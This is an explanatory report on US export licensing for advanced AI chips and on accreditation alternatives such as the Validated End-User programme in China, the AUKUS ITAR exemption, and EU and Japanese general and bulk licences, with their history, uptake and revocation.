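# Accreditation-based export authorisations for AI chips and cloud access

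## How chip export licensing works and what an accreditation changes

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. The controls are meant to keep companies headquartered in China, and in other countries under a US arms embargo, from obtaining computing power that could support military or intelligence work. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US export rules for civilian goods and goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter normally needs a government licence for each sale of controlled chips (the restricted AI chips, or servers containing them) to a restricted destination.

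Accreditation replaces sale-by-sale licensing with a standing permission. The government examines a company, and the company accepts duties such as securing its sites, reporting on its chips and admitting inspectors. Exporters can then ship chips to it without individual licences. The value of accreditation depends on the licensing procedure it replaces.

### One order of AI servers

Suppose a server maker in Texas sells a hundred servers, each holding eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. The exporter first has to establish whether the EAR applies. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, covers everything located in the United States and US-origin items anywhere in the world. It also covers foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled US content, and certain foreign goods made with US technology or software. That last category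 is important for AI hardware because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips. The rules would still apply if the company assembled the servers in Taiwan and shipped them straight to Malaysia.

Next comes classification. Each controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number: 3A090 for the chips themselves and 4A090 for computers containing them. In 2023 BIS added ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records, to pick out products that belong under another number but reach the same performance. What decides whether a chip falls under 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance (TPP):

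TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each one is a multiplication plus an addition, which manufacturers count separately in their data sheets. TPP is therefore the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each operation. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

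Nvidia's specification for the SXM server version of the H100 gives about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, excluding the doubled figure for "sparse" calculations, which the EAR does not count. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 8-bit rate is twice as high, so multiplying it by 8 gives the same TPP. This is more than three times the 4,800 threshold for the top tier of the control, paragraph 3A090.a (the threshold is lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area). The total TPP is roughly 127,000 for one eight-chip server and about 12.7 million for the whole order.

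The exporter then looks at the destination. The EAR sorts countries into overlapping groups. Groups A:1, A:5 and A:6 contain allies and partners, D:1 contains countries of national-security concern, D:4 those of missile-technology concern, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. China is in all three of these D groups; Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in D:4. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026 that requires licences for top-tier chips going to D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries. The rule also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, meaning the movement of exported goods to an unauthorised user or use. The Malaysian order therefore needs a licence, unless the buyer belongs to a US-headquartered corporate group.

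If the buyer had been in Germany, the destination alone would not have triggered a licence requirement, but the buyer's identity still could have. Since November 2023, the EAR has applied a headquarters test, based on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of where the company operates. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that supplying these items to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau requires a licence, even at a site elsewhere. It issued the guidance after exporters asked whether it was still enforcing the requirement. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, advise sellers to research a customer's corporate structure as well as its address. Exporters also need a licence to ship to particular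 companies named on separate lists.

Finally, an end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on what somebody will do with the item, such as developing weapons of mass destruction. It can apply to a shipment that raises no other problem. These controls generally depend on the exporter's "knowledge", which the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes "an awareness of a high probability". Officials may infer awareness from a wilful avoidance of facts, so an exporter cannot escape the control by declining to ask. Morgan Lewis also concludes from recent enforcement cases that a signed assurance from the customer is not enough when other evidence suggests it is false.

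### Application and review

The exporter applies through BIS's online system. For AI chips, it must attach a purchase order or equivalent contract and state the total TPP of the items, according to the August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade rules. BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on the purchase order. A data-centre operator that buys in six instalments should therefore expect its supplier to file six applications, unless it commits to the full quantity at the start.

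BIS's *Part 750* describes how BIS reviews a licence application. BIS examines the items, the end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. Within nine days of registering the application, it must approve it, return it, announce its intent to deny it, or refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If a department sends no reasoned recommendation in that time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

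If departments disagree about an application, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A dissenting department then has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which votes within 11 days. The next appeal, to a cabinet-level board, must also be made within five days, and the board has 11 days to vote. A department then has five days to appeal to the President. These stages can take up to 51 of the 90 days that BIS allows for resolving an application or referring it to the President.

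Applicants can wait longer than the 90 days, because days spent negotiating conditions with them or seeking assurances from a foreign government do not count. Days spent on a pre-licence check usually do not count either. In this check, US officials verify who the recipient is and whether the application describes the recipient truthfully. If the recipient or its government prevents the check, the agencies consider that in their decision.

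The agencies do not start from a blank page. For each combination of item and destination the EAR lays down a review policy, and there are three main ones:

- Under a presumption of approval, the agencies grant the licence unless they find a reason not to.
- Under case-by-case review, they start with no lean either way and weigh the particular transaction.
- Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show why this sale should be an exception.

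One paragraph of the eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, which also contains the chip controls, sets three licence review policies for a group of items that includes quantum-computing technology. It prescribes a presumption of approval for countries in Country Groups A:1, A:5 and A:6, a presumption of denial for those in D:1 and D:5, and case-by-case review for all others.

For AI chips, the licensing policy can depend on small differences between sales. Since January 2026, an H100 shipped directly from the United States to a customer in China can receive case-by-case review if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The same chip sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial, Morgan Lewis notes. Even under a presumption of approval, exporters must apply for a licence and wait for a decision.

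A licence covers only the items, end uses and parties in the application. The exporter must tell the other parties which conditions apply to them. BIS can revoke any licence without notice, and a licence obtained through a false statement is void from the day of issue.

US licensing rules continue to apply after delivery. Under BIS's definitions, sending the servers from Texas to Malaysia is an export. If the Malaysian operator later ships them to Thailand, that is a reexport. Selling them to another company in Malaysia, or putting them to a different end use there, is an in-country transfer. Reexports and in-country transfers can each require a new licence, which must be obtained by whoever reexports or transfers the servers, even if they have never dealt with a US official.

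### Four ways to relax a control

A government that finds this procedure too slow or too strict for some trade can loosen it in several ways, which differ in who does the checking and what the government can later take back.

| Route | Who checks whom | When | What BIS can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with conditions | Agencies check all parties to one transaction | Before each transaction | That licence |
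| Licence exception | The exporter checks its own transaction against the rule | At each shipment | The exception, for all its users |
| Approved-party list | Agencies check a named company | Before the first shipment, then periodically | That company's status |
| Exclusion by headquarters | The exporter checks where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters | At each shipment | The exclusion, for all companies it covers |

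A licence can carry demanding conditions, such as laboratory tests of the chips or know-your-customer checks, in which the buyer finds out who its own customers are, who owns them and what they want the chips for. But these conditions apply to only one sale, and the licensing process starts again for the next.

BIS's *License Exceptions* (2023) describes a licence exception as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence. Anyone who meets the conditions may use it without applying, and the government may not know about the shipment when it happens. One exception for advanced chips allows some transfers even within D:5 countries without notification to BIS, according to the Federal Register (2024). Exceptions save work for both exporters and officials, but no official checks the recipient beforehand.

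An approved-party list restores the official examination and applies it to a company. The EAR's rules on thermal-imaging cameras contain a small example. BIS may name "authorized companies" in a camera licence that can receive certain cameras to build into civilian products, to be distributed only in A:1 countries. To qualify, a company must have received licensed exports before, be able to make the product, and have had no Commerce or State Department enforcement action against it in the past two years. There must also be no relevant negative intelligence about it and no unacceptable risk of diversion. Such approval can end. The full title of BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) includes removals from the Validated End-User programme, the EAR's main list of pre-approved recipients.

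An exclusion based on where the buyer is headquartered also lets chips arrive without a licence, but it involves no vetting of the buyer's conduct. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the new licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other added countries does not cover chips destined for US-headquartered companies, provided that BIS receives certain reports. Careless and careful American operators therefore qualify on the same terms, while a Malaysian operator cannot qualify however good its security is.

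### The bargain behind accreditation

Accreditation follows the approved-party model and adds continuing duties. Instead of reviewing each transaction, the government reviews the company once, in much more depth. The review covers ownership, site security and how the company screens its own customers, which would be hard to justify examining for a single application. The company also commits to keep reporting and to let inspectors in. This prior promise of access helps when BIS checks delivered goods in other countries, because BIS acts as far as possible within the host country's laws.

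An accredited company gains speed and, probably more important, certainty. A data centre operator must commit money to land, power and buildings long before the last server arrives. If each purchase needs a separate licence, a later refusal could leave half the building empty.

Accreditation also changes the consequences of a violation. An operator that breaks the terms of one licence risks losing that order, and may also face fines and hurt its later applications. An accredited operator can lose its route to all future chips at once. This gives the government leverage, but only over companies that expect to keep buying, and withdrawing the status does not recover chips already delivered. An error in the initial vetting also does more damage than an error on one licence, because it affects every shipment until somebody notices. The operator's continuing duties therefore matter at least as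 much as the initial vetting.

How much a company gains from accreditation depends on the licensing rules it already faces. A US cloud company in Malaysia can receive chips without a licence, so it has little reason to accept inspections. A Malaysian competitor might accept substantial requirements to save months on every order. A company facing a presumption of denial would gain access to chips it could not otherwise buy, so a government can reasonably ask more of it than of a company that would only save time.

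The licensing steps above are a poor fit for renting out computing power, because they apply to items that somebody ships or hands over. A customer who uses the Malaysian servers over a network receives no item, and according to Morgan Lewis, BIS's longstanding position was that such remote access is not in itself an export. A licence review can examine the operator that buys the servers, but the customers who use them may sign up months later and change from week to week.

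## The Validated End User programme for chip factories in China

The main American experience of accrediting foreign companies comes from the Validated End-User (VEU) authorisation, which BIS opened for China in June 2007. US policy then was to approve exports for civilian use in China and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen its military. BIS's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) added a licence requirement for about 20 groups of products when the exporter knew they were meant for military use. It also let selected civilian companies receive controlled goods without individual licences.

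### Joining the list

A company in China could apply for itself, or a supplier could apply on its behalf. US agencies could also nominate a company, which could decline. The application set out the company's ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any relationship with government or military bodies. It listed each item the company wanted, with its technical specifications, its intended use and the address where it would be used. The applicant also had to describe its record-keeping system. Someone with authority to bind the company signed a promise to keep the items in civilian use and to admit US officials.

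The Commerce Department began with four internal reviews, according to *Export Controls* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. Officials checked the company's ownership and licensing history, looked for adverse enforcement information, assessed whether the requested items suited its business, and asked the intelligence agencies about the parties.

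The End-User Review Committee, which is chaired by the Department of Commerce and includes the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, made the decision. It considered whether the company's record was exclusively civilian, whether it had complied with US export controls, and whether it could meet the programme's conditions and would accept on-site reviews. The committee also looked at the company's relationships with other firms and the host government's record on export controls. It had 30 days from the circulation of a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for further information. The committee needed a unanimous vote to admit a company or add an item to its authorisation, but only a majority to remove either.

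BIS listed each approved company in the EAR, with the items it could receive and the sites where it could receive them. Any supplier could then ship those items to those sites. The programme excluded items controlled for missile-technology or crime-control reasons. Each company also received an advisory opinion with its own conditions, which could limit the kinds of chips it made with the equipment. The status had no expiry date, but the agencies could revise, suspend or revoke it.

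A supplier had to obtain the VEU's certification of end use and compliance before its first shipment. Every February, the supplier reported to BIS the quantity, value and classification of its shipments to each VEU in the previous calendar year. The VEU could use the items only at sites it owned or effectively controlled, and had to show reviewers its records on request, including on site. Commerce officials told GAO that they also did desk reviews of every VEU twice a year, using public data, company reports and intelligence. The committee could order a site visit if those reviews gave it reason to.

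Some exporters who commented on the draft rule objected that a public list would reveal their best customers to competitors. BIS replied that many Chinese buyers already had several American suppliers, all of whom would benefit. One commenter proposed a "gold card" that would let trusted exporters sell to any qualified customer in China. BIS refused because it wanted the government to decide which customers were qualified. Other commenters warned that China's Ministry of Commerce would not allow the inspections. BIS answered that it would keep explaining the programme to the Chinese government and encourage its cooperation.

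### Few early users

The committee approved the first five companies in October 2007, and BIS listed them in *Approved End-Users and Respective Eligible Items for the People's Republic of China* (2007). In 2006 the five imported nearly $54.3 million of US goods under licence, about 18% of all licensed exports to China, according to the trade law firm Barnes Richardson. Three of them could receive chipmaking equipment or materials: Applied Materials China, Shanghai Hua Hong NEC and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

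By June 2008 only one of those three had received anything under the programme. GAO found that about 6% of the US chipmaking equipment exported to China since the first approvals was shipped under VEU, and the rest under licences. Exporters had obtained three licences for goods that VEU already covered. One company was still upgrading its administrative systems, and another blamed a slowdown in its industry. A third reported that some suppliers preferred their existing licences because Commerce had started asking VEUs for an extra Chinese government document.

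Commerce had also expected that fewer applications from familiar customers would free its staff to examine unfamiliar ones. The director of its technology evaluation office was less sure, because applications were rising every year and the time saved might only keep scrutiny at its existing level. Two VEUs told GAO that the status helped them plan by removing some of the uncertainty of waiting for licences.

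### A promise of access that China could block

The extra document resulted from a dispute over inspections. In October 2007, the month of the first approvals, China's Ministry of Commerce barred companies in China from hosting foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. Each approved company had promised to admit American inspectors, but the ministry could now stop it from doing so. The ministry also asked the United States to approve no more VEUs until the two governments had agreed on terms for the visits.

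Commerce fell back on a 2004 understanding on visits to check licensed goods, which allowed inspectors to visit only if the buyer had obtained an End-User Statement from the Chinese ministry. In the 2007 rule, BIS had told exporters that VEU shipments would not need these statements and had called VEU reviews "separate and distinct" from visits under the understanding. But by April 2008, BIS was asking all five companies to obtain the statements voluntarily.

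GAO also found no agreed procedures for choosing which companies to visit or for conducting the visits. The US export control officer in Beijing did not know of any. GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the programme until it had these procedures and an agreement with China.

Commerce rejected the report's premise, arguing that the 2004 understanding already covered every export-control inspection in China, that general procedures existed, and that officials had to tailor each review to the company. GAO replied that the selection procedures were still a draft, that the general procedures dealt with single licensed items, and that access depended on companies voluntarily taking on paperwork. GAO had the stronger case, since Commerce had requested only one review and then agreed with Beijing to postpone it.

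Commerce reached a classified agreement with China on the visits in January 2009 and did not suspend the programme. Its officials later told GAO that reviews had begun, and GAO then closed both recommendations as implemented. Because the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell how much notice the inspectors had to give or what they could see.

Ordinary licences had not guaranteed inspection either. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials going to China. Of these, 903 (about 62%) carried a condition requiring a check after delivery. GAO described the checks Commerce carried out as limited, but Commerce did not let it publish the number.

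### The choice of companies

The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that tracks weapons proliferation, argued in *In China We Trust?* (2008) that two of the first five companies in the programme failed its test of exclusively civilian work. China Electronics Corporation, a state conglomerate that makes military electronics, owned a majority of one of them, Hua Hong NEC, through a chain of companies. The US Justice Department had described another China Electronics subsidiary as a "technology procurement arm of the People's Liberation Army". The other company, BHA Aerocomposite Parts, was a joint venture of Boeing, the American materials maker Hexcel and AVIC I, which built China's fighters and bombers.

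The group also explained that a VEU could cheat by ordering more of a controlled item than its factory needed and passing the surplus to a military affiliate. BIS might learn of the shipments only from the suppliers' annual reports, and the penalty could be no more than loss of VEU status. BIS had said in 2007 that breaches could also lead to enforcement action, though that is harder to carry out against a company in China. Like GAO, the Wisconsin Project wanted the programme suspended. It repeated its concerns when Aviza Technology China joined the list, and Representative Ed Markey used its data to attack that approval.

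Burns (2008), an export lawyer, agreed that Hua Hong NEC was a problem but defended the choice of BHA because the Chinese partner held only a third of the venture and the past export violations of Boeing and Hexcel had not involved the Chinese military. Commerce told GAO that none of the five was a "Chinese company". Two were subsidiaries of US companies, two were joint ventures with partial Chinese ownership, and the fifth had listed its shares in New York and Hong Kong.

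That reply did not address the objection to Hua Hong NEC, since a partial owner can still hold a controlling stake. The committee's factors concerned the record of the company that would receive the goods, while the Wisconsin Project wanted the agencies to take full account of its affiliates too.

SMIC had attracted less attention, although it was then China's most advanced chipmaker. The agencies had approved it unanimously in 2007, but in December 2020 the Commerce Department cited its links to China's military industry and put it on the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence for US goods. SMIC had become one of the main targets of US chip policy.

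### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

Foreign-owned memory factories joined the programme well before it became controversial again. The Chinese units of Hynix, the South Korean company now called SK Hynix, already had Validated End User status when BIS updated their names in 2012. BIS added Intel's factory in Dalian in 2013, according to Visual Compliance's *Addition and Revision to the List of Validated End Users* (2013).

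The programme became far more valuable in October 2022, when BIS restricted exports of American equipment to advanced chip factories in China, including foreign-owned ones. Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and servers. SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi and now runs the Dalian plant, which also makes NAND. BIS gave both companies a temporary waiver. A year later it replaced the waiver by widening their VEU listings, after working with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS says VEU program is loophole* (2025). TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, obtained a similar authorisation for its plant in Nanjing.

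The 2023 authorisations were much broader than the original scheme, for which BIS had insisted in 2007 on matching a list of items to each company's business. They covered most US-origin goods, software and technology for making chips. The first VEUs had saved time on licences that the agencies were generally willing to grant, whereas the new ones exempted the Korean companies from a new control designed to hold back chipmaking in China.

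### Withdrawal on 120 days' notice

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it was ending the arrangement. The formal rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), removed Samsung's Chinese unit, one SK Hynix unit and Intel Dalian from the programme, effective 31 December. Intel had already sold the Dalian factory to SK Hynix. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported that TSMC had announced its Nanjing factory would also lose its status on 31 December.

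The rule gives no reason for removing the companies beyond the committee's decision. In a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS called VEU a "Biden-era loophole" and argued that the change would put the companies on a par with competitors, because no US-owned factory in China had the same privilege. "Biden-era" fits the broad permissions of 2023 but not the programme itself, which dates from the presidency of George W. Bush. BIS did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the programme's conditions.

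The companies had 120 days from publication of the rule to obtain licences. BIS said it intended to grant licences to keep existing factories running, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. It expected the change to produce 1,000 additional licence applications a year and 495 hours of extra work. That is about half an hour to complete each form, and it excludes the time a factory spends waiting for an answer.

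### A year at a time

BIS then created a substitute much like VEU, called the "Fab License". *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C79* (2026), a Census Bureau notice to exporters, describes how it works. The factory obtains the licence through an agent in the United States and gives the licence number and any relevant conditions to its suppliers, who then ship without applying for their own licences. The licence can cover every type of controlled item except missile-technology goods, crime-control goods and the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light.

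| | Ordinary licence | VEU | Fab License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Usually the exporter | The factory | The factory, through a US agent |
| Duration | Generally two years in 2008 | No expiry date | One year for the Korean plants |
| Suppliers covered | One | Any supplier of the listed items | Any supplier to whom the factory gives the number |
| To continue | New application | Nothing, unless the agencies act | New approval |

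If factories apply once on behalf of all their suppliers, the number of new applications should be well below 1,000. The companies mainly lose their open-ended authorisation. Samsung and SK Hynix have operated under annual approvals throughout 2026, and TSMC announced at the start of the year that it had an annual licence for its Nanjing factory.

Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* that the two Korean companies are raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 and upgrading existing production lines. In October Samsung confirmed to Reuters that it was modernising its factory in close cooperation with Washington, according to Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026). This seems to conflict with BIS's statement that it would not license upgrades. Either BIS has applied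 the policy more loosely than it announced, or the companies have found improvements allowed by the licence conditions, which are not public.

Neither Samsung nor SK hynix appeared to have its approval for 2027 by 9 December 2026, when Kwon (권, 2026) published *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*. A day earlier, a US House committee had released a defence bill that would push allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment for China. The bill exempts existing factories whose owners are headquartered outside China and other countries of concern. The Korean-owned plants would therefore escape the new limits but would still need their annual licences.

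### Reliance and revocation

A chip factory is unusually vulnerable to losing a licence because it costs billions of dollars, can't be moved, and needs a steady supply of parts, maintenance and new tools. SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to pay Intel about $9 billion for a business that included the Dalian plant. It completed the purchase in March 2025, five months before the announcement that the plant would lose its Validated End User status.

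Reliance also restrained the US government, because cutting off the plants completely would have disrupted memory supplies, hurt an ally's largest companies and cost American toolmakers their sales. BIS's real leverage was therefore over the plants' growth. In the press release announcing the withdrawal, BIS also promised to license existing operations, and four months later it had a replacement permission in place.

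That leverage may have deterred investment in the United States. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, had planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), which cites two people who spoke to Reuters. Kwon writes that Solidigm meant to pay for them partly by expanding production in Dalian. On 4 December Reuters reported that Solidigm had dropped the plan after delays in US permission to bring equipment into the Chinese plant. Solidigm has not confirmed this and says that it has no definite plans. The link may be weaker than the reports suggest, because a company seeking a licence has reason to present an American investment as dependent on it.

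The 2025 decision probably weakened VEU as an incentive more than a revocation for misconduct would have. When a company loses its status for diverting equipment, every other holder has a reason to comply. Samsung and SK Hynix lost theirs because a new administration disliked the policy, and a perfect compliance record would not have saved them. Companies that expect such revocations will spend less on security and accept less inspection to gain accreditation. They may also rush to install equipment while they still can, which is the opposite of what a government worried about Chinese capacity would want.

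The 2007 rule treated removal for a breach and removal after a policy change the same way. A majority of the committee could end a company's status for any reason, with no minimum notice, and only a dissenting agency could appeal. A government could instead keep fast removal for breaches and promise several years' notice, or continued supply to existing sites, when its policy changes. Such a promise would make the status more valuable to its holder, but it would also bind the government when its view of a company changes for good reason. SMIC was on the list, and a promise of several years' notice would have required the government to keep the company's authorisation in place for that long after deciding to end it.

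## Trusted users in defence trade and in other countries' export law

The VEU programme vetted companies whose own government could stop them from keeping their promises. For arms exports to two close allies, the United States required each ally to make its export law comparable to American law before its companies could join a list of approved users.

The United States formed the AUKUS security partnership with two allies, Australia and the United Kingdom, in 2021. Its first pillar will give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and its second covers joint work on other advanced military technology. American arms exports fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs separately from the EAR. Since September 2024, ITAR section 126.7 has let approved parties in the three countries exchange most military goods, technical data and services without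 a licence.

### Comparable laws first, then a list

Congress ordered the exemption in the defence act for 2024, on condition that the President first certified each ally's export controls. The State Department told Congress in August 2024 that Australia and the United Kingdom both qualified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026). The same paper describes how the United States used an older exemption for Canada as leverage. In April 1999, after unauthorised exports and reexports, the State Department removed several kinds of arms from that exemption. Canada tightened its controls, and the department widened the exemption again in 2001.

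Under eCFR's *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*, every sender, recipient and broker in an AUKUS transfer must belong to one of three groups:

- US persons registered with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) and eligible to export;
- national government departments of the three countries;
- British and Australian "Authorized Users" on a list that DDTC keeps.

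American companies therefore qualify by registering, while British and Australian companies must be vetted by two governments. The exemption is unavailable for a whole transaction if any party to it is unlisted, so the British guidance *AUKUS* (2024) told logistics firms and raw material suppliers to join if they handled items on the US list of controlled arms.

A senior official of a British company starts the application by submitting an expression of interest, with a separate form for each legal entity. The Ministry of Defence reviews eligibility, with particular attention to the risk of diversion, and nominates successful applicants to DDTC. The American review could take up to 60 more days, according to the *AUKUS authorised user community guidance note* (2024). Australian companies apply through their defence department's online portal and fill in an additional US form. The whole Australian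 process can take up to 120 days.

Applicants also sign terms and conditions agreed between the governments. If a British company uses American technical data received under the exemption to build a component, the component stays subject to US rules on reexport, so sending it to France, for example, would need separate American authorisation.

### Exclusions and records

The exemption covers transfers to or within the three countries' territory. It does not cover anything on the Excluded Technology List, which includes naval nuclear propulsion and much missile technology. Classified goods can qualify, but the usual security rules still apply to them.

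*Export Control Changes for the AUKUS Partnership*, by Johnson, Heidema and colleagues, reports that officials from the three governments estimated that about 80% of existing commercial defence trade by value was eligible. The State Department later checked three months of licence requests for the two allies and found that the list would have excluded about 18% of them. Its final rule, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), gives an average processing time of 16.6 days for those excluded requests. When licences are processed that quickly, a vetting process of up to 120 days is worthwhile mainly for companies that make many transfers.

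In the rule, the department also explains why it would not let companies decide which items fell under a missile-related restriction. If a company misclassifies an item in a licence application, an official can catch the mistake before the item ships, but under an exemption the item will already have shipped by the time an official could catch it.

The regulation also caps the value of a transfer, with the cap linked to the sums above which the State Department must notify Congress of an arms sale. Congress abolished that notification for exempt AUKUS transfers in its defence act for 2026, but the cap was still in the regulation in June 2026.

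Companies certify their own transfers and keep the evidence. An older text of the ITAR record-keeping rule on FindLaw requires each record to include a description of the item, the end user's name and address, the stated end use, the date, the method of transmission and the person responsible for the transaction. For exports under its own law, Australia also requires notice to its defence department before the transfer. Unlike record-keeping alone, this gives officials a chance to see a doubtful shipment in advance.

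### Slow uptake

The users' list has grown in both countries, with more members in Australia than in Britain. A British minister's early figures, reported by Airforce Technology, were 98 approved British entities, with 171 more in process, and 344 in Australia. By October 2025 there were roughly 250 British and 600 Australian members, the defence trade body ADS told the House of Commons Defence Committee (*Committee oral evidence*, 2025). The State Department's figure that December was "over 700" for the two countries combined, so the ADS numbers may be a little high.

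The committee's chair said that companies sometimes waited months or longer to join the list. Samira Braund of ADS acknowledged "significant processing delays" and said the British export licensing office had taken as long as four to six months to process some licence applications, though she thought the wait had fallen to about one month. Matthew Evans of techUK, which represents technology companies, described a "cultural hesitancy" among British firms about anything involving ITAR. A month earlier, committee member Fred Thomas had relayed a complaint from industry that "there may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025).

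Some companies did benefit. Johnson and colleagues describe a large contractor that received American technical data for work on a British platform within a couple of days of joining the list. Britain's Ministry of Defence used the exemption to let Australian personnel train on American equipment, so it did not have to identify large amounts of older equipment and amend dozens of agreements. At the October hearing, Harry Holt of the engineering company Babcock said the new measures were a little faster than the old process. They made little difference to Rolls-Royce, which builds submarine reactors, because a treaty between the governments already covers nuclear propulsion.

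American industry has focused on the exclusions. Dak Hardwick of the Aerospace Industries Association called the list "longer than we would like" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The State Department has promised to review the list every year for the first five years, but in its final rule the department rejected most requests to shorten it.

Companies eligible for exemptions have kept applying for licences. In February 2026, senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters encouraging industry to use exemptions instead of applying for licences by default, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* (2026). Two months later, the Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) called for stronger uptake by British companies, especially small ones. Suppliers to the first Chinese VEUs had also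 kept using the licences they knew. One likely reason is that a licence gives an exporter an official decision to rely on, while an exporter using an exemption is responsible for its own interpretation of the rules.

The State Department now hopes to introduce a broader measure, an ITAR "general license" that would pre-approve transfers of some military items to trusted allies (Brunnstrom, 2026, *US hopes to move soon on defense licensing mechanism for partners*). The Korea Daily describes the items as low-sensitivity and expects South Korea's defence and shipbuilding industries to benefit (*ITAR general license*, 2026). A year earlier, the department rejected a suggestion for an open general licence covering reexports from the AUKUS countries to other allies.

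### Accrediting the exporter

European and Japanese law relies more on the exporter. Any exporter that meets the published conditions may use a general licence, as with a US licence exception. A global licence, called a bulk licence in Japan, goes to one exporter and covers many shipments. These licences usually require an internal compliance programme, as do some general licences. Such a programme consists of written procedures for classifying products, screening customers, training staff and stopping suspicious orders, along with a named manager in charge and regular internal audits.

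The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) contains a general authorisation called EU007, for software and technology that a company shares within its own group. A German manufacturer could use it to send controlled design software to a laboratory it owns in India. The conditions are strict:

- The exporter registers with its national authority before first use and runs an internal compliance programme.
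- The recipient is a subsidiary or sister company that the group fully controls, in one of the listed countries.
- The recipient uses the material only for the group's commercial product development, and returns and deletes it when the work ends or another company buys the recipient.
- The exporter reports on its use of the authorisation every year.

The regulation relies on the German company's control over the laboratory in India rather than on vetting by officials. For sales outside the group, the manufacturer could apply for a global authorisation, which normally lasts up to two years and also requires a compliance programme unless the national authority considers one unnecessary.

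Britain's counterpart to the AUKUS exemption, the Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations), combines this approach with a list. An exporter must first become an authorised user, then register for the licence under exactly the same name. It must also keep records and accept audits. An earlier version of the *Open general licence (AUKUS nations)* set extra conditions for exports that did not support a British defence contract. The exporter needed approval under F680, a Ministry of Defence procedure for releasing sensitive material abroad. It could supply only the end user named in that approval and had to keep a record of that end user for inspection. In April 2026 the government extended the licence to the three countries' armed forces, including when they are deployed, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2026/10* (2026).

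Japan's "special general bulk licence" lets an exporter make repeated shipments of many controlled items for up to three years. The trade ministry examines the company's compliance programme, inspects it on site before granting the first licence, and requires a yearly self-assessment. The exporter still has to check the customer and intended use for each transaction. If it learns that the goods may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, the bulk licence no longer covers the sale.

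Like Samsung and SK Hynix, Japanese exporters have lost a standing permission because of a policy change. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export three chipmaking and display chemicals to South Korea, so suppliers could no longer use their bulk licences for those shipments. Japan's trade ministry cited damaged trust and weak export management, while the South Korean government regarded the move as retaliation for court rulings on wartime forced labour. The restriction lasted until March 2023.

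### Whom to vet, and who should do it

| Permission | Whom the government approves | Who does the vetting | Who may receive the items |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AUKUS exemption | Foreign parties at either end; US companies only register | Partner government, then the State Department | Listed users, registered US persons and national governments |
| Australia's own exemption | The exporter | Australian defence department | Any person or company of the three countries, in those countries |
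| EU007 | The exporter | No prior vetting; national authority registers and supervises | Group companies in listed countries |
| Japan's special general bulk licence | The exporter | Japanese trade ministry | Customers that pass the exporter's checks, in permitted destinations |

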